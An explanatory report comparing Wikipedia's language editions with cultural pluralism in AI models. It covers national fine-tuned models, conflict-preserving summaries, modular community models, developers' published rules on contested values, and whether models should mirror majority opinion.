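The answer can also have a dominant frame, meaning that it attributes every view correctly but is organised around one culture's questions. For example, if somebody asks whether adults should live with their ageing parents, an answer that weighs personal freedom against family duty divides the subject the way an individualist would, even if it gives duty more space.

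Under the separate-editions plan, a steerable model or a set of national models answers from the perspective of a particular culture. A Polish user could get a biography that dwells on hardship because Polish readers admire people who overcome it. The drawbacks are that cultures can become isolated from one another and a small group can take control. The Romanian and Hungarian articles on the Battle of Posada cite almost entirely different sources, and a small group controlled the Croatian edition for most of a decade. A separate model for each country would likewise be an obvious target for a government or faction seeking control.

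National versions may also be nearly the same model. Some of the researchers who tested the six Indian models have since built training data for national versions (*PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026). They took survey answers from 100 people in each of 20 countries and kept only the questions about what people ought to do. They then used language models to turn each person's answers into realistic dilemmas, each with a reply the person would probably prefer and one they wouldn't.

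The researchers used these data to fine-tune a separate copy of a small Llama model for each of five countries: India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They tested the copies on 900 open-ended dilemmas and compared the results with a different survey, which covered managers in 62 societies. Fine-tuning brought the copies between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India) closer to their countries' survey results. Just telling the original model where the user was from brought it at most 6.3% closer.

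People noticed the difference too. Without knowing which model wrote what, Indian and Japanese raters chose the fine-tuned model's answer as more typical of their country's values about 70% of the time. In Brazil the figure was 58%, which could be chance. (The raters saw only dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, so the difference would probably be harder to notice in ordinary use.)

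Each copy had moved towards its own country, but the five copies remained far more alike than the five countries are. They kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries, or 30% when the researchers used supervised fine-tuning instead of direct preference optimisation.

The better plan may depend on the question. In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, Dhingra (2026) argues that variation between answers is good for some purposes and bad for others. Someone who asks how to manage severe pain needs the same dosage facts as everyone else, but also a range of treatments to consider. Similarly, casualty figures for a battle shouldn't depend on the user's country, while a judgment of the general might. Dhingra notes that current models tend to put several perspectives into one answer rather than give different answers, so they are already closer to the one-article plan.

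### Asking a model to keep the disagreement

The one-article plan needs a model that can summarise a dispute without settling it. Creanga and colleagues tested this on the Night Attack of 1462, using the conflicting Romanian and Turkish Wikipedia articles:

1. A language model extracted the main factual claims from each article.
2. It paired the claims that conflicted, such as a Romanian claim of victory and a Turkish claim that the attack was a failed assassination.
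3. It wrote a summary, following one of four instructions.
4. A separate copy of a language model scored the summary from 0 to 1 for neutrality and for how well it preserved the conflict.

| Instruction | Neutrality | Conflict preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the sources | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Write a diplomatic report that both sides could accept | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Write as a peer-reviewed historian | 0.97 | 1.00 |
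| Preserve the conflict and attribute each claim | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After the plain request, the model tried to resolve the dispute and often chose one side's version, for example on whether the attack succeeded.

Creanga and colleagues define a neutral summary as one that reports the disagreement and attributes the claims without endorsing either side. The last instruction asks for almost exactly that, so its perfect score mainly shows that the model followed the instruction. The test also covered only one event, and no Romanian or Turkish readers judged whether the summaries were fair. The score differences among the three careful instructions are too small to mean much. The more useful result is that all three did far better than the plain request, which is probably closest to what most users would type.

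A developer could build such an instruction into its chatbot. This might reduce the problem Östling and Kurfalı found, where models given conflicting articles usually repeated one account and ignored the other. But the instruction can only preserve disagreements that appear in the sources. If a search retrieves only the Romanian article, the model has no conflict to report.

### Systems that combine several models

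Another approach is to generate the missing views. Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, connected a large model to six small "community" models. They had fine-tuned each small model on a different kind of text, namely news or social media posts from the political left, centre or right. When somebody asks a question, the community models each write a comment. The large model can then use the comments in three ways, one for each sense of pluralism:

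- For an Overton answer, it summarises all the comments.
- For a steerable answer, it picks the comment that best fits the perspective the user asked for, and bases its answer on that.
- For a distributional answer, it calculates the probability of each possible answer once per comment, then takes a weighted average.

With two communities, the weighted average is

P(answer) = w₁ × P₁(answer) + w₂ × P₂(answer), where w₁ + w₂ = 1

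Suppose the large model gives "agree" a probability of 80% after reading the first community's comment and 30% after reading the second's. If the first community makes up 60% of the population, the weighted average is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 60%. If it makes up 40%, the average is 50%. Whoever sets the weights therefore has a lot of influence over the answer.

People can add a new community to the system without rebuilding everything else, which is also one of Wikipedia's best features. The large model's weights don't change, so the method also works with closed models. With this method, the share of relevant values that answers covered rose by 68.5% on average.

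But the six communities came mostly from American and other Western sources, and the results reflected this. The system's match with national opinion improved most for the United States (25.8%) and least for Nigeria (9.3%). One version of Llama 2 matched Nigerian opinion better without the community models. Adding a model trained on descriptions of African cultures brought answers 6.7% closer to opinion in Nigeria and Kenya without worsening the match elsewhere. Still, using one model for all of Africa is a very crude way to represent a community.

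The large model also included only about half of the community models' comments (51.2%) in its final answer, and about a third of the answer's sentences contained something that no community model had contributed. On Wikipedia, an editor who deletes a paragraph leaves a record and the author can object, but here a community's view can disappear without anyone having argued against it.

These models are old, but later projects have developed the idea. *Whispers of Many Shores* (2025) uses several cooperating models to adapt answers to the user's culture, and *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) applies a related method to medical questions. *CuMA* (2026) criticises fitting conflicting cultural values into a single set of parameters, and instead uses a mixture of adapters, small sets of parameters that developers add to a model.

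*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) suggests showing the user several distinct voices instead of blending the views. The user could challenge each voice, and it would be obvious when one was missing. But the voices could easily become caricatures.

Any such system also needs a rule about who may join. Feng and colleagues warn that hateful fringe groups could train community models too. Whoever keeps them out will have much the same power as Wikipedia's administrators and could misuse it in the same way.

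### What developers' rules say about contested values

OpenAI's published rules mostly follow the one-article plan. Under the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* (2025), a model asked whether euthanasia should be legal should generally describe the relevant laws, social norms and "varying cultural perspectives" without "taking a stance". Asked about a fundamental violation of human rights, such as slavery or genocide, the model should clearly say that it is wrong.

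One of OpenAI's examples is about the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. A good answer explains why communities trust jirgas and mentions that some rulings have drawn criticism on human rights grounds, while a bad one recommends replacing jirgas with modern courts.

OpenAI's rules are close to Wikipedia's neutrality policy. The one important difference is that Wikipedia's editors weigh a view by its prominence in reliable sources, while OpenAI wants the attention a view gets to depend on its "level of acceptance and evidential support". OpenAI doesn't say whose acceptance counts. Few people in the Netherlands oppose same-sex marriage and few in Nigeria support it, so the right balance depends on whether the model should consider the user's country or the whole world.

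OpenAI's limits on localization also have gaps. They make an exception for legal compliance, and they protect only rules above the lowest level of authority, which OpenAI calls "guideline". The rule that no topic is off limits is a guideline, so a localized ChatGPT could perhaps avoid some subjects. Elsewhere, though, the document treats refusing to discuss controversial topics as a way of steering users. OpenAI encourages other companies that build on its models to observe these limits but doesn't require them to.

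The planned version for the United Arab Emirates could test the rules. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in February that it was meant for the country's government. One person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped it would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI planned to keep offering the global ChatGPT there as well. OpenAI also forbids using its models for manipulation or to erode participation in civic processes, even in its projects with governments. It is unclear whether a chatbot that favours the monarchy would break that rule. Nationalists had to take over Croatian Wikipedia to control what it published, but a government may be able to get a similar result as a customer.

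Anthropic's constitution takes a similar approach, though the company notes that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the document. *Claude's new constitution* explains that Anthropic uses the constitution in training but that Claude's answers might not always live up to it. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

Rules about contested questions only help when a model treats a question as contested, so even following them perfectly would leave a large gap. A model could be strictly neutral about euthanasia and still have the secular, self-expressive defaults that Zhang and colleagues found in answers to everyday requests.

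### Lessons from Wikipedia's institutions

Small communities need reviewers from outside. Editors on Croatian Wikipedia complained for years with little effect, because the people they complained about ran the local procedures. AI projects can rely on even fewer people in a given language, and a single volunteer wrote all of Aya's Zulu examples. Reviewers need to know the language but not depend on the group, and such people can be hard to find. Serbs can read Croatian, but few Croatian nationalists would accept a Serb's verdict on their history, so a mixed panel would probably work better than a single reviewer.

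Developers could also keep better public records. Researchers could work out what happened to the article on Jasenovac because Wikipedia keeps old versions and discussions. Public decisions help editors coordinate, too. Johnson and colleagues cite research that found that once editors have judged a source unreliable, the median time it stays in an article falls by two-thirds.

OpenAI and Anthropic let anyone copy and reuse their rules, but they don't share most of the examples and ratings they use to put those rules into practice. It is as if Wikipedia published its neutrality policy but hid every article's edit history. Developers could easily improve on this by publishing each new model's answers to a fixed set of contested questions alongside the old model's answers.

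The Cebuano edition, with its millions of near-identical pages, shows why developers should check quality before they count languages or examples. *PLURAL* has about 500,000 comparisons, but they come from the survey answers of only 2,000 people. Agarwal and colleagues tested the comparisons for five countries and found that most of the national differences in the original answers had survived. A program could identify a person's country 78% of the time from the generated comparisons, compared with 89% from the original answers and 20% by guessing. But developers would still need human readers to catch the kind of fluent nonsense that ruined the Greenlandic edition, because a check like this would miss it.

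Finally, original local writing probably deserves more money than further translation. Translations add little about the readers' own culture, which may be why several Indian models still reflected a largely foreign outlook. Paying Yoruba speakers to write about Yoruba life might help more, though nobody seems to have compared two otherwise identical models, one trained on translations and the other on original writing.

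### Where the comparison fails

Anyone who notices a mistake on Wikipedia can usually correct it in a minute, and the next reader sees the correction, whereas ChatGPT users can only report mistakes. Users of an open-weight model can change their own copies, but not anyone else's. Changes to a model can also have side effects, as the fine-tuning of the Polish model Bielik did. Retrieval is a partial exception, since a chatbot that looks up a Wikipedia article can use the corrected version.

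Conversations with chatbots are also private, so two people who get different answers may never find out. Wikipedia editors who disagree have to work on the same article. A model can copy the format of a balanced article, but its users don't have with each other the kind of argument that improved it.

Most large models serve many languages at once, so both faults and knowledge can spread from one language to another. Wikipedia's editions are more separate. The Croatian takeover didn't stop the English edition from describing Jasenovac accurately, but when Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 on Chinese state news, its answers in Japanese shifted too. Much local material never reaches English Wikipedia, while a model that has learned something from Telugu text can sometimes explain it in English.

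Wikipedia's editors also have more power over their encyclopedia than users have over an AI model. They write most of their own rules and choose their administrators, while a developer alone decides how to post-train its model. Editors who are unhappy with an edition can copy its text and start a rival. Leaving a closed model is harder because users can't copy it.

Forking an open-weight model takes computing power, but light fine-tuning like Bielik's needs very little. Communities can therefore change some of a model's opinions this way, but they can't easily change most of what it knows.

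Forks of open models could be safer from government censorship than an encyclopedia. China blocked Wikipedia, but Albergotti argues that governments will find it harder to control open models that run on a phone, especially if dissidents share their own versions.

The biggest difference is that an encyclopedia reports values and an assistant acts on them. An article about arranged marriage can describe five views of it. If a woman asks a chatbot to write to her parents about a man they have chosen for her, a neutral summary of the debate would be no use to her. The letter has to accept him, turn him down or ask for more time.

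OpenAI's solution is to leave the decision to the user. In one of its examples, somebody asks whether to end a relationship, and the model should help the person think it through rather than answer yes or no. This seems sensible, but it isn't culturally neutral, because it assumes that the decision belongs to the individual, and many families would disagree. The approach may also partly explain why Jeripity Venkata found models' family advice more individualist than opinion in most of the countries tested.

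### Should a model mirror the majority?

Suppose developers could make a model match the values of any population exactly. They would still have to decide whether they should.

Agarwal and colleagues built *PLURAL* to mirror people's values, including unpopular and illiberal ones. If a respondent thinks bribery is justifiable, or that men have more right to a job than women, the dataset includes examples that defend that view. "We do not impose our values on the dataset," they write. If researchers at an American university had deleted the opinions they disliked, the dataset would have shown people in other countries mostly agreeing with them.

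OpenAI has a similar worry about its own power. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* argues that if OpenAI's models decided which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Supporters of mirroring can add that "common standards" for AI have so far come mainly from a few companies in rich countries.

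The main objection is that a population's values include the majority's opinions about minorities. If most people in a country think men should get jobs first, a model that mirrors them might advise an employer to turn women away, even though those women belong to the same culture. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the disagreement in the five countries they studied was within each country, but appeals to respect for a culture often assume that its members agree.

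*PLURAL* ran into this problem. On average across the five countries, fine-tuning moved the models closer to local values on seven of nine cultural dimensions, but hardly at all on gender equality. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the models' safety training may have limited the change, since matching some countries' values would have meant endorsing unequal rights to work. They could test this by repeating the experiment on a model without safety training. They don't claim to know whether a closer match would have been faithful representation or "the reproduction of harmful bias".

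Common standards are easy to defend in extreme cases such as slavery, which hardly anybody objects to a model condemning. They are harder to defend on subjects such as gay rights, divorce and blasphemy, where large majorities in different countries hold opposite views and see each other's as a serious moral error. In practice, local law can settle the matter. Albergotti describes how, in a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, a user who asked about gay rights might get only a message that the request breaks the law. OpenAI would have taken no stance, but a gay teenager there would still get no answer.

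Rebecca Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, argues that researchers should reveal whose values a model expresses rather than prescribe what those values ought to be. Both sides would then know what they are arguing about, but measurement can't resolve the dispute because a developer still has to choose some default.

The case for mirroring depends a good deal on what the model is doing. When it describes a country, it should report people's views accurately, including hostile ones, because a gay traveller, for example, needs to know what the locals think. When it advises people about their own lives, their own values matter more than their country's average. When it helps someone make decisions about others, such as whom to hire, the case for common standards is strongest, because the people affected didn't choose the model or its values.

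Many requests don't fit neatly into one of these categories, though. A father who asks how to stop his daughter from marrying outside their religion wants advice that fits his values, but she is the one getting married. A model that helps him puts his values first. If it tells him to let her decide, it puts its developer's values first, or perhaps his daughter's.
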